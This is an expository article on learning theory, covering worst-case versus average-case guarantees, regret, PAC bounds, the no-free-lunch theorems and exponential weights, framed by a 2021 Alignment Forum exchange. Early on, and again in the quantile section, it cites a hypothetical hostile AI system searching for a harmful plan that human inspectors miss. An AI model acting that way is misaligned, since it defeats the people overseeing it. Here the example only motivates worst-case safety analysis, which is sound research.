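# Weakening statistical assumptions in learning theory: between worst-case guarantees and benchmark tests

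## The disagreement and the terms it uses

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well programs that learn from examples will do on new cases. Its results are guarantees, such as that a certain kind of spam filter, after training on a given number of messages, will misjudge at most a certain share of new ones. Nearly all such guarantees depend on a statistical assumption, which is a claim about the probability distribution of the data. The usual assumption is that new messages come from the same source as the old ones and that each message is independent of the rest. When spammers change their wording, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies, although the mathematics behind it is still correct.

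Theorists have therefore tried to assume less. The extreme form of this approach is the worst-case guarantee, a bound that holds for every case in a stated set, with no claim about which cases are likely. Most practitioners instead run their systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them measure and compare systems without proving anything. People disagree about how far theorists can weaken their assumptions before the guarantees become unattainable or uninformative, and about whether the effort is worthwhile when a benchmark is available.

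### An exchange from December 2021

A short version of the dispute took place on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began with a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), which lists several reasons for assuming the worst case and warns against confusing them. One reason is that something may be optimising against you. If ten people inspect a hostile AI system's plans for hidden harm, the system will search for a plan whose harm they miss, so the rarity of such plans offers little protection. Another reason is that the worst case can be convenient to work with. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a scheme that is secure under that assumption is also secure when the eavesdropper reads less. Shlegeris contrasts the hostile system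 with the ordinary procedure for training neural networks, which does not aim to produce a dangerous model. In training, how common dangerous models are matters more than whether any exist. In the terms of learning theory, a probability distribution is a sensible way to model cases that nobody chooses, but its use is doubtful when someone is choosing them.

One commenter added that the worst case is also easier to think about. The commenter called it the second-simplest assumption, after assuming that the problem never comes up, and said that theorems about average behaviour often arrive long after worst-case bounds. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose side of the exchange is preserved in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, answered that this depends on the field. In machine learning, he wrote, worst-case problems are usually impossible to solve because of the no-free-lunch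 theorems (roughly, no learning method beats any other across all conceivable problems). One can treat a single facet of the environment as worst-case, but must then choose among many facets. Steinhardt had tried this with a method that kept a few statistical assumptions and took the worst case everywhere else, and he judged it too brittle for practice.

In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, David Dalrymple drew the opposite conclusion from the same theorems. He argued that the worst-case problem is "so easy it's trivial", because a brute-force search, which tries every possibility in turn, is already worst-case optimal. In his view, making progress requires moving on to averages, which are harder. But he conceded to the practitioners that, once some averaging is necessary, it is harder to weaken the statistical assumptions without making the problem trivial again than to evaluate a system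 against benchmarks.

Steinhardt replied that the worst-case optimum may well be easier to find but will in most cases be unacceptably bad. Dalrymple agreed, and separated two tasks that the word "solve" had covered. He said that optimising for the worst case is usually easier than optimising for the average, but that satisficing for the worst case (reaching a level that is good enough) is necessarily harder and, in machine learning, typically impossible. A third commenter argued that good predictions in the worst case are out of reach, but that low regret in the worst case is a sensible goal, though less useful than solving the problems at hand and trying the same thing again tomorrow.

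One participant called the problem impossible and another called it trivial, but they agreed within a few comments. Explaining how both can be right requires some definitions and one small example.

### Loss, risk and regret

A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. *On Online Learning for Economic Forecasts* uses the example of a financial crisis. The outcome y is 1 if a crisis occurs and 0 if it does not, a forecasting rule produces a forecast ŷ from the data available beforehand, and the loss ℓ(y, ŷ) compares the two. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. Nobody can compute the loss until the outcome is known, so anyone choosing a rule today needs some other criterion.

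The traditional criterion is risk. Suppose that a probability distribution D governs the examples, meaning that D assigns a probability to every possible combination of input x and outcome y. The risk of a predictor h is its expected loss on a new example from D:

R_D(h) = E[ℓ(y, h(x))], with (x, y) drawn from D.

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the error rate. The learner almost never knows D and has only a sample from it. The standard assumption is that the sample is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is a separate draw from the same distribution, as when someone draws balls from an urn, puts each one back, and never changes the contents. Crisis data violate both parts of this assumption. A crisis in one quarter makes a crisis in the next more likely, and the economy of 2020 does not follow the same distribution as the economy of 1950. Theorists call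 a result distribution-free when it holds for every D, but such results usually still assume i.i.d. data.

A learner also needs a set of predictors, called the hypothesis class H, to choose from or at least to be compared with. For crises, H might contain every rule of the form "forecast a crisis when credit growth exceeds t per cent", one for each threshold t. In the realizable case, some rule in H makes no errors. In the agnostic case, no such rule is assumed to exist, and the learner is compared with the best rule in H, whatever its error rate.

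Regret does without D altogether. Over T rounds it is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed predictor in H, picked in hindsight:

Regret = Σ ℓ(y_t, ŷ_t) − min over h in H of Σ ℓ(y_t, h(x_t)).

A forecaster who errs in 30 quarters out of 100, when the best threshold rule would have erred in 26, has a regret of 4. This calculation uses no probabilities, so a learner can aim for low regret even against an adversary, an imagined opponent who chooses the data to make the learner fail. But a forecaster who errs in 52 quarters when the best rule errs in 50 has a regret of only 2 and is no better than a coin. *Low-Regret Learning* (2012), a notebook page, notes that people often call this field "online learning", although an algorithm that takes its examples one at a time can also aim for low risk.

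A benchmark score is an average loss or success rate over a fixed set of tasks. If those tasks are an i.i.d. sample from the distribution a user will encounter, and nobody has tuned the system to them, the score estimates the risk. Otherwise it measures performance only on those tasks, and any conclusion about other tasks needs an assumption that the score does not justify.

### Three ways to choose

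Let θ stand for whatever the designer controls (a policy, a predictor, a whole learning algorithm), let x stand for the environment, and let f(θ, x) be the resulting score, with higher scores better. Three rules for choosing θ differ only in how they treat x:

| Rule | Choose θ to attain |
|---|---|
| Best case | max_θ max_x f(θ, x) |
| Average case | max_θ E_x[f(θ, x)], with x drawn from D |
| Worst case | max_θ min_x f(θ, x) |

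D appears only in the average-case rule, so only that rule requires a statistical assumption. The other two require just a set of environments.

Dalrymple argued that the worst and best cases should be easier to handle than the average case. For any given θ, a single environment determines the minimum, whereas every environment with positive probability contributes to the average. The best case is easier still because the two maximisations can be done in either order, so one can choose the best environment before knowing which θ will be used. For example, the best input for nearly all sorting algorithms is a list that is already in order, but the worst input varies from one algorithm to another.

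This describes the formulas fairly but leaves out the work of finding the worst environment. Anyone who can draw examples from D can estimate an average from a few hundred of them, but those examples may not include the environment that sets the minimum. An environment that turns up once in a thousand draws, for instance, will be missing from a sample of a hundred about 90% of the time. That is perhaps why Steinhardt, who had worked on such problems, found minimal assumptions far harder to work with in general than "the empirical distribution in front of you".

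### Optimising and satisficing

Take two policies and three equally likely environments, and let a score of 5 be acceptable.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Policy B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average-case rule picks A. The worst-case rule picks B, because B's worst case is 2 and A's is 0, even though B is unacceptable in every environment. The rule has worked as designed, but the best worst case available is still poor, which is a simple example of Steinhardt's complaint.

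If we add a fourth environment in which both policies score 0, A and B each have a worst case of 0. Both are then worst-case optimal, and the rule no longer helps us choose between them. A policy C that scores 0 everywhere is worst-case optimal too. The guarantee "This policy is optimal in the worst case" has become trivial, because a useless method also satisfies it. Dalrymple's point concerns the same table.

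Here v is the best attainable worst case, max_θ min_x f(θ, x), and c is the acceptable level. Optimising means finding a θ that attains v, however small v is. Satisficing means finding a θ whose worst case is at least c, which is possible only if v is at least c. With four environments, v is 0 and c is 5. Every policy attains v but none reaches c, so the problem is both "trivial" in Dalrymple's sense, which concerns v, and "impossible" in Steinhardt's, which concerns c.

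The results of a worst-case analysis depend almost entirely on which environments go into the set. Weaker assumptions admit more environments, and an extra environment can never raise a policy's minimum score, so v can only fall or stay the same. If v falls below c, no method gives an acceptable guarantee. If it falls further, to a score that even a useless method secures, worst-case optimality no longer distinguishes good methods from useless ones. Conversely, if a designer has good grounds for excluding environments 3 and 4, the worst case is 12 for A and 2 for B, and the worst-case rule picks A, the policy that everyone would want.

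In a later objection in *cli's shortform*, the user cli sides with Dalrymple, arguing that people nearly always want the optimal solution, not merely a good one. cli also disputes that the worst-case optimum is unacceptably bad, at least if the score perfectly captures what people value, but grants that this isn't a safe assumption in practice. The example is evidence against cli's claim even under that assumption, because its scores are by stipulation exactly what the designer values and the worst-case rule still chooses B. A perfect score function rules out disasters in which a system excels at the wrong thing, but it doesn't raise v.

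There is a good reason to want an acceptable worst case all the same, where one can be had. For every θ, the score in any environment is at least the minimum over environments. Take the average of both sides, and

min_x f(θ, x) ≤ E_x[f(θ, x)].

If the minimum is at least 5, the average is also at least 5. Steinhardt made the same point in the thread, saying that whatever passes in the worst case must also pass on average. Satisficing for the worst case can therefore never be easier than satisficing for the average. The inequality holds for every distribution over the stated set, and worst-case guarantees are attractive because the user need not know D. The converse fails, since A averages 8 and scores 0 in environment 3. No such inequality holds between the two optimising problems, because the policy with the best minimum and the policy with the best average may be different, as they are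 here.

The third commenter proposes judging each policy by how far it falls short of the best available policy in the same environment, rather than by its raw score. Over the four environments, A falls short by 0, 0, 2 and 0, while B falls short by 10, 10, 0 and 0. The worst shortfall is 2 for A and 10 for B, so a worst-case rule applied to shortfalls picks A. The fourth environment no longer affects the choice, because no available policy could have done better there. Regret over a sequence of predictions follows the same idea. However, a small shortfall does not guarantee a score of 5, or any other level, when the best available policy is itself bad.

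### Performance at a quantile

Dalrymple thought theorists had neglected an option between the average and the worst case, which is to ignore a small fraction of the environments and take the worst of the rest. Engineers who run large websites routinely do this with delays. If the 99th percentile of response time is 300 milliseconds, 99 requests in 100 finish within 300 milliseconds, with no limit on how long the other one takes. Brave New Geek's *Everything You Know About Latency Is Wrong* explains that a typical value is a poor guide to delays because they never resemble a normal distribution and the "common case" is often less common than people think.

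In Dalrymple's formula one fixes a probability p and chooses θ to maximise

sup{k : P_x[f(θ, x) > k] > p},

that is, the highest level k that the score exceeds with probability greater than p. Go back to the three equally likely environments and set p at 0.6. Policy A scores 12 with probability 2/3, which is more than 0.6, so its value is 12; the value of B is 2, and the rule picks A. Set p at 0.7 and two environments out of three no longer suffice. The value of A drops to 0, and the rule picks B. As p approaches 1 the rule turns into the worst-case rule over all environments that have positive probability, and at p = 0 it is the best-case rule.

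A quantile is thus an adjustable compromise, but it doesn't measure how bad the outcomes below it are. At p = 0.6, policy A would still have the value 12 if it scored minus a thousand in environment 3, although its average would drop. Brave New Geek makes the same complaint about engineers who look only at the 95th percentile, which it describes as a way to hide the bad part. A quantile also requires a probability distribution over environments, since "a small fraction of the environments" means a small probability. If an adversary chooses the environments, as in Shlegeris's example of the hostile AI system, it will look for harmful ones in the neglected fraction.

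Dalrymple named one large exception to the neglect: the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, PAC for short, in which most distribution-free guarantees take their form. Let a learner receive a sample S of m i.i.d. examples from D and return a predictor h_S. In the agnostic case the guarantee reads: for every distribution D,

P_S[R_D(h_S) ≤ min over h in H of R_D(h) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

"Approximately" refers to ε, the most by which the learner's risk may exceed that of the best predictor in the class. "Probably" refers to δ, the permitted chance that the training sample leads to a larger excess. In the realizable case, the best predictor has a risk of 0, so ε bounds the learner's risk itself. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner then has at least a 99% chance of producing a predictor with an error rate of 5% or less.

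That one line uses every device in this section except the best case. The guarantee is worst-case over D because it must hold for every distribution. It is also a quantile over samples. In Dalrymple's formula, θ becomes the learning algorithm, x becomes the sample S, and the score becomes minus the excess risk, which then reaches at least −ε for every p below 1 − δ. The risk itself is an ordinary average over new inputs.

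The guarantee uses a quantile over samples, not the worst case, because no method can guarantee good results on every sample, even in a tiny problem. Suppose there are two possible inputs, equally likely, and the learner sees twenty examples. With a chance of about one in 524,000, all twenty show the same input, and the learner finds out nothing about the other. No method can do well on such a sample except by luck. Setting δ to one in a thousand allows the guarantee to exclude these samples.

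The guarantee allows for misleading samples through δ. It also uses ε to bound only the average error over inputs, so a predictor can fail on every input of a rare kind. Users notice these failures more. If 5% of mail is in Welsh, for example, a spam filter with a risk of 5% could misjudge every Welsh message and still satisfy its guarantee, as long as it classified all other mail correctly.

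## Learning an arbitrary labelling: the no-free-lunch theorems

The PAC guarantee compares a learner with the best predictor in a class H. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a stronger guarantee, in which the learner achieves a low error rate whatever pattern the true labels follow, with no class for comparison. Several theorems share the name, and the simplest needs only four points.

Suppose a spam filter looks at two features of a message, whether it contains a link and whether the recipient knows the sender. That gives four kinds of message, a, b, c and d, and each kind is either spam (1) or not (0). In the training data, a is spam and b is not, and the filter must label c and d. There are four ways to label c and d, all consistent with the data. The table gives the number of correct labels, out of two, for each guess and each possible true labelling.

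| Guess for c, d | Truth 0, 0 | Truth 0, 1 | Truth 1, 0 | Truth 1, 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Any guess for c and d gets one of the two labels right on average over the four completions. Whichever label the filter gives c, two of the completions agree with it and two do not, and the same is true of d. This holds however the filter arrives at its guess and whatever the labels of a and b are, so the average over all 16 labellings is also one right out of two.

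*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) restates the general result, which Wolpert first published in the 1990s. If every labelling of a finite set of inputs is equally likely, all learners have the same expected error on the inputs outside the training set. With two labels, that error is 1/2. Learning the correct label after each prediction doesn't help. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who predicts on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, and finds out each day. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods, and each method is right on all three days in exactly one history and wrong on all three in exactly one other. The result depends on the loss. Under squared loss, a forecast of 0.5 always loses 0.25, which is better than the average loss of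 0.5 for a forecast of 0 or 1.

### A task that defeats the learner

The version in the standard textbook, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), concerns the worst case, so it avoids the objection to averaging over all labellings, which is that nobody meets them all equally often. The course slides *No Free Lunch* give it in full. For any learner and any training-set size m smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a realizable distribution D on which the learner has a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Realizable means that some labelling has zero error under D. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised the theorem for an archive of computer-checked proofs.

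The proof reuses the four-point argument with 2m inputs that are equally likely under D. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of them unseen. Averaged over all labellings, the learner's error on the unseen inputs is 1/2, so its risk averages at least 1/4. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so for at least one labelling this learner has an expected risk of at least 1/4. For that labelling, the risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because otherwise its expectation would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8, which is 1/4.

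This proof uses the uniform average over labellings only to show that some labelling is bad for the given learner, and does not assume that labellings are actually drawn uniformly. A different learner can learn the bad labelling perfectly by always returning it.

The best possible guarantee is worse when the inputs far outnumber the examples. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 kinds of message, and 10,000 training examples cover less than 1% of them. By the same argument, every learner has some labelling on which its expected error is at least 49.5%. Tossing a coin guarantees 50% on every labelling, so no learner's worst-case guarantee can beat the coin's by more than half a percentage point. Steinhardt's "impossible" and Dalrymple's "trivial" both describe this best guarantee, which is unacceptable and which a useless method almost attains.

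### Searching for a maximum

Dalrymple's remark about brute force fits a neighbouring problem, search. Someone has N options with hidden scores, can test one at a time, and wants the best. Let one option score 1 and the rest 0, and let an adversary decide which. Whatever order a method follows, the adversary can put the 1 on the option that the method tests last. Every method then takes N tests to reach it, and so does going through the options alphabetically. Exhaustive search ties for worst-case best, along with every other method that never repeats a test. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this optimal performance is about 209 billion attempts. (A random order does better if the adversary has to commit before the searcher draws it. The expected number of tests is then (N + 1)/2.)

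AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on AI risk, quotes Dalrymple's remark and extends it. At one extreme, predicting an unknown computable environment is easy because the optimal method is known, which is to run every possible program and average their predictions. At the other, tic-tac-toe is easy because it is so specialised. The site places the hard and important problems between these extremes. However, the optimal prediction method is easy only to write down, since no computer could finish running it.

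Dalrymple concluded that progress requires averages, but averaging helps only if the distribution favours some problems over others. A method then does well to the extent that it suits the favoured problems. The original no-free-lunch theorem is about an average that favours none. If the winning option is equally likely to be any of the N options, then alphabetical order, random order and the most ingenious order all take (N + 1)/2 tests on average. Wolpert gives a more striking case. When the goal is a low score, a procedure that moves towards higher scores wins on as many problems as one that moves towards lower scores, if each win is weighted by its margin.

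### Choosing the worst method on purpose

Cross-validation is a common way to choose among learning methods. It hides part of the training data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the candidate that makes the most errors. For a fixed list of candidates, each procedure turns data into predictions, so each is a learner and the theorem covers both. Wolpert concludes that, over all labellings, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it, when wins and losses are again weighted by margin.

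He objects that preferring cross-validation presupposes some relation between the candidate methods and real problems, and that nobody has formalised that relation. He adds that contests with hidden test sets rest on the same presupposition, so the argument, if sound, applies to benchmarks as well. He doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation or claim that real problems follow a uniform distribution, and he admits that it is hard to construct labellings on which anti-cross-validation wins.

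Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply in two steps. They first reject the weighting. Under a uniform distribution over labellings, the labels already seen carry no information about the others, however many there are, so the assumption amounts to saying that learning is impossible. Wolpert had argued in 1996 that anyone who relies on a non-uniform distribution must justify it. They answer that he has to justify his, and they doubt that an objective distribution over learning problems exists at all. (The philosopher Gerhard Schurz looks for a justification that needs no such distribution, in "meta-induction", which imitates whichever predictors have done best so far.)

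They then point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model. Empirical risk minimisation takes a sample and a hypothesis class, and returns the member of the class with the fewest errors on the sample. For every D, given n i.i.d. examples, its expected risk exceeds that of the best member by at most √(ln|H| / 2n), where |H| is the number of predictors in the class. The opposite procedure, which returns the member with the most errors, has an expected risk within the same bound of the worst member's. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to its list of candidates. These guarantees give a clear reason to prefer an algorithm to its opposite with the same model, though they do not justify the algorithm without reference to a model.

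Both sets of theorems are correct, and a calculation shows why they don't conflict. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the bound is 1.9 percentage points. If the opposite procedure does at least as well as risk minimisation in expectation, the error rates of the best and worst rules in the class can differ by at most twice that, or 3.7 points after rounding. So the opposite procedure can match or beat risk minimisation only on labellings where all the rules have similar error rates. This is usually the case when all labellings are weighted equally and there are many more inputs than examples, because every rule in the class is then likely to be wrong about half the time.

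Wolpert objects that such bounds count errors on all inputs, including those in the training set. This makes little difference in large problems. With 40 evenly distributed yes-or-no features and fewer than a million examples, Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the gap between this error and the error on unseen inputs below about one in a million. Wolpert's deeper objection is that the bounds fix the labelling and average over samples, whereas a user has one sample and doesn't know the labelling. This is true of PAC guarantees in general, and nobody can turn δ into a probability about the sample in hand without a prior distribution over labellings. But a bound that holds for every labelling also holds on average under any such prior, so i.i.d. data and a useful class are enough to justify preferring risk minimisation to risk maximisation.

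The choice of class still needs to be justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that reasons for choosing it will rest on earlier inductions, which also need reasons, and that this leads back to Hume's problem of how past experience can justify any prediction. They also accept that their account is less clear for deep neural networks, where the class alone is far too large and the training procedure does much to restrict the predictors.

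### A preference for simple labellings

A more ambitious response is to look for one preference that suits every problem worth solving. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, propose a preference for simplicity. They find the uniform distribution absurd because, after a thousand years of blue skies, it would make a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. They measure the complexity of a labelling by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need one about a million bits long. Their prior gives more weight to labellings with shorter programs.

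Lattimore and Hutter prove that under this prior some learner has an expected error below 1/2, at least when it has seen all but a fixed number of labels in a sufficiently large problem. The all-ones labelling keeps a fixed share of the probability however large the problem grows, so a learner that has seen only ones does better by predicting more ones. They call the result "unfortunately extremely weak".

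A second, more useful result bounds the error of their algorithm, which picks the simplest labelling consistent with the training data. Suppose there are n inputs, a small share θ of them have known labels, and the true labelling has complexity K given the inputs. The error on the rest is then below roughly 2K/(nθ), apart from some constants. For a million inputs, a tenth of them labelled, and a labelling that a 1,000-bit program can produce, the bound is about 2%. The training inputs must be well spread. For example, if the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits and the label is the first bit, a learner trained only on the first eight strings in numerical order gets only zeros as labels, predicts zero throughout, and is wrong on every remaining string. Choosing the training inputs at random avoids this.

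No computer can carry out the algorithm exactly, because no program can always find the shortest description, but standard compression software gives an approximation. Wolpert answers that the approach assumes a particular prior and is consistent with his theorems. He is right about the mathematics, because the textbook theorem applies to this learner as to any other, and the learner fails on labellings that have no short description. Lattimore and Hutter regard such labellings as no more interesting than coin tosses. Their case therefore depends on a belief about which problems matter, but this belief is much weaker than most models require because it favours no particular kind of structure.

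### Comparing with the best rule in a class

Learning theorists usually settle for the more modest agnostic PAC guarantee, with a class H fixed in advance. For a finite class, two tools are enough to prove that a learner can meet this guarantee.

Take one rule h, chosen before anyone looks at the data, and let L_S(h) be the share of the m training examples that it gets wrong. Each example is like the toss of a coin that lands on "error" with probability R_D(h). Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed share is far from the true rate:

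P[|L_S(h) − R_D(h)| > t] ≤ 2e^(−2mt²).

The learner, however, picks its rule after seeing the data, so it may pick one whose sample error is low only by chance. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability that at least one rule in H has a sample error more than t away from its risk is therefore at most 2|H|e^(−2mt²).

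Now set t = ε/2 and suppose that no rule is further off than that. Let h_S be the rule with the lowest sample error and h* the rule with the lowest risk. Then

R_D(h_S) ≤ L_S(h_S) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(h*) + ε/2 ≤ R_D(h*) + ε.

The middle step holds because h_S has the lowest sample error. To keep the chance of failure at or below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

With that many i.i.d. examples, the learner meets the guarantee.

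In the realizable case, *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a shorter argument. Some rule makes no errors, so the learner can discard any rule that makes even one. A rule with a risk above ε survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Adding up over the class gives

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

Both formulas depend on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so a class can be large, up to a point, without requiring too many examples. The textbook mentions the class of all predictors that a C++ program of at most a billion bits can implement. It is finite, but even in the realizable case the formula requires about 14 billion examples for ε = 0.05. For the class of all labellings, ln|H| is the number of inputs times ln 2, and the formula requires nearly 14 times as many examples as there are inputs. A class that excludes nothing therefore leaves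 the original problem unsolved. If the class is very small, even its best member may be of little use. For example, if H contains only "everything is spam" and "nothing is spam", a learner can easily come close to the best member, but neither member distinguishes spam from other mail.

Many useful classes, such as the threshold rules for credit growth, are infinite, so they can't be compared by counting their rules. They can be compared by their VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that a class shatters. A class shatters a set of points if, for each possible labelling of those points, some rule in the class produces it. Rules of the form "1 if x exceeds t" shatter any single point but no pair, because none of them can label the smaller number 1 and the larger 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Straight lines that divide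 a plane have VC dimension 3, and rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4.

In the sample-size formulas, the VC dimension replaces ln|H|, up to constants and logarithmic factors. An infinite class can therefore be learnable from few examples. One of the textbook's exercises is to learn which papayas are tasty from their colour and softness, when the tasty ones fill some rectangle. Choosing the smallest rectangle around the tasty examples requires at most 4 ln(4/δ)/ε examples in total, or 351 for an error of 5% and a confidence of 95%.

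If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size works for every distribution. The proof of the no-free-lunch theorem needs only 2m inputs that can be labelled in any way, so it also applies to a class of infinite VC dimension, which shatters sets of every size. A worst-case guarantee over distributions is therefore possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

### The price of dropping realizability

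The two formulas differ a good deal in practice. The table gives the number of examples that each requires at a confidence of 95%.

| Class and permitted error | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rules, ε = 0.05 | 199 | 8,478 |
| 1,000 rules, ε = 0.025 | 397 | 33,910 |
| 1,000,000 rules, ε = 0.05 | 337 | 14,004 |

Halving ε roughly doubles the realizable figure and quadruples the agnostic one. In the realizable case a single mistake eliminates a rule, and a rule with a 5% error rate gets through 199 examples without a mistake only about once in 27,000 attempts. In the agnostic case every rule may make mistakes, and the learner has to count them to distinguish, say, a 20% error rate from a 25% one. The random error in these measured rates shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Both columns give sufficient sample sizes, which may be larger than a given problem needs,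 but the square in the agnostic formula reflects a real difficulty when the best rule is far from perfect.

The additional 8,279 examples in the first row are needed for a guarantee that holds even when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule errs 10% of the time, the learner's rule will, with 95% confidence, err at most 15% of the time. The realizable guarantee does not apply in that situation, and with 199 examples the agnostic formula only limits the excess error to 33 percentage points. The larger sample size is the relevant one for most real data, since two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different.

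Neither formula counts computing time, which can also be an obstacle. A computer can try each of 1,000 rules, but there are too many linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, to try them all. Linear programming quickly finds one that fits the sample perfectly, if one exists. Otherwise, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it in a reasonable time on every large sample, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Much faster methods are available when the inputs follow a convenient distribution such as the normal, and theorists have found ways to test that assumption on the data.

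## Predicting a sequence chosen by an adversary

All the sample sizes in the previous section depend on the assumption that data are i.i.d., which fails when spammers rewrite their messages after seeing which ones got through. Suppose instead that an adversary who knows the forecasting method picks a sequence of zeros and ones, and the forecaster has to predict each bit before seeing it.

If the method is deterministic, the adversary can work out every prediction beforehand and choose the opposite outcome. A forecaster who makes 10,000 predictions then gets all of them wrong. A predictor that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1 make 10,000 errors between them, because exactly one of them is wrong in each round. The better of the two therefore errs at most 5,000 times, so the forecaster's regret against this pair is at least 5,000. Copying whichever of the two has the better record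 so far doesn't help, because that method is also deterministic.

A forecaster who tosses a fair coin avoids this if the adversary must fix each outcome before the toss. The expected number of errors is then 5,000 on every sequence, even one in which every outcome is 1. A better method would be random enough to resist the adversary but would also learn from easy sequences.

### Exponential weights

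The standard method of this kind combines the predictions of N "experts", which can be rules, programs or people. It has one setting, a positive number η called the learning rate.

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and predict what that expert predicts.
3. After the outcome, multiply the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η), and leave the other weights alone.
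4. Go back to step 2.

The proof of the regret bound tracks the total weight, which starts at N. Let q_t be the share of the total weight held by the experts who are wrong in round t, which is also the probability that the forecaster errs in that round. Step 3 multiplies the total weight by 1 − q_t + q_t e^(−η), and by Hoeffding's lemma this factor is at most e^(−ηq_t + η²/8). The forecaster's expected number of errors, L, is the sum of the q_t, so after T rounds the total weight is at most N e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

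The best expert, with L* errors, has a final weight of e^(−ηL*). One expert's weight cannot exceed the total, so

e^(−ηL*) ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large, because the forecaster is slow to abandon bad experts. A large η makes the second term large, because the forecaster overreacts to single errors. The sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the bound becomes

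L − L* ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 152 extra errors, or 1.5 percentage points. The best learning rate is 0.061, so an expert loses about 6% of its weight with each error, and an expert with 100 more errors than another has about 1/430 of its weight. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts, and is 263 with a million.

The derivation uses no statistical assumptions, so the bound holds for every sequence, including one that an adversary builds round by round with full knowledge of the weights. It does require that each outcome arrive after the prediction and that the forecaster's random picks be unpredictable.

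No other method can do much better than exponential weights against an adversary. Suppose that the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, and that one expert always predicts heads and the other always predicts tails. Every forecaster makes 5,000 errors on average in 10,000 rounds. The better expert, picked in hindsight, makes about 4,960 on average, because it predicted whichever side came up more often. The average regret is therefore about 40 for any forecaster, while exponential weights guarantees a regret of at most 59.

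### What low regret is worth

Low regret has little value when every expert is bad, as in the earlier example of the crisis forecaster. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the guaranteed error rate is better than random guessing only if some expert errs less than 48.5% of the time, and the theory doesn't ensure that such an expert exists.

Low regret can also be misleading when the adversary reacts to the forecaster, because regret counts each expert's errors on the sequence that occurred. If spammers change their wording in response to a filter, a different filter would have faced different messages, and might have made far fewer or far more errors than it does on the actual messages.

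These limits help to settle a disagreement about guarantees in general. The statistician Andrew Gelman has argued that a guarantee always comes from an assumption, so people who say that their method has a guarantee and a rival's does not are really saying that they make an assumption and the rival doesn't. He has no objection to assumptions, as long as people remember that the guarantee depends on them. The obvious counterexample is the regret bound, which holds for every individual sequence, including the worst one that a hostile searcher can find. The bound therefore doesn't depend on a hidden assumption of randomness. A defender of Gelman's claim might suspect one because nearly all long binary sequences look random, and a counting argument might work only for those.

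Gelman accepts that algorithms can have other guarantees, such as on how many steps they take, and limits his claim to the accuracy of estimates and predictions. Within that limit he is largely right. A regret bound guarantees that an algorithm will make few more errors than the best expert. To conclude that it will make few errors, we must also assume that some expert is good, which is an assumption about the data. The regret bound doesn't need this assumption only because it is a weaker guarantee.

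### Regret and the problem of induction

Schurz thinks this weaker guarantee is enough to solve Hume's problem. The rules of his meta-induction, like exponential weights, favour the methods with the best records, and their regret is low in every possible world. So if any available method predicts well, meta-induction will predict nearly as well, and someone can adopt it without first believing that nature is regular.

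Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that his theorems apply to meta-induction as well, so its error rate averages 1/2 over all binary sequences. He reconciles this with the regret bounds by pointing out that they compare methods within each world. Suppose that method A makes ten fewer errors than method B in one of eleven worlds, and one more error in each of the other ten. Their averages are equal, as the theorems require, but A never makes more than one error more than B, while B can make ten more than A. Wolpert accepts that such an asymmetry, which he calls a "free lunch", exists. He denies that it gives a reason to prefer A, because under conventional Bayesian decision theory only the averages matter, and a person who gave the eleven worlds equal probability would be indifferent.

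He also doubts that the result has much to do with science, because scientists usually consider only a few theories at a time and do not switch among them after every observation. Switching less often does weaken the guarantee, which depends on frequent updating. Considering only a few theories is less clearly a problem, since a short list makes the regret bound smaller, although it also makes it more likely that every theory on the list is bad.

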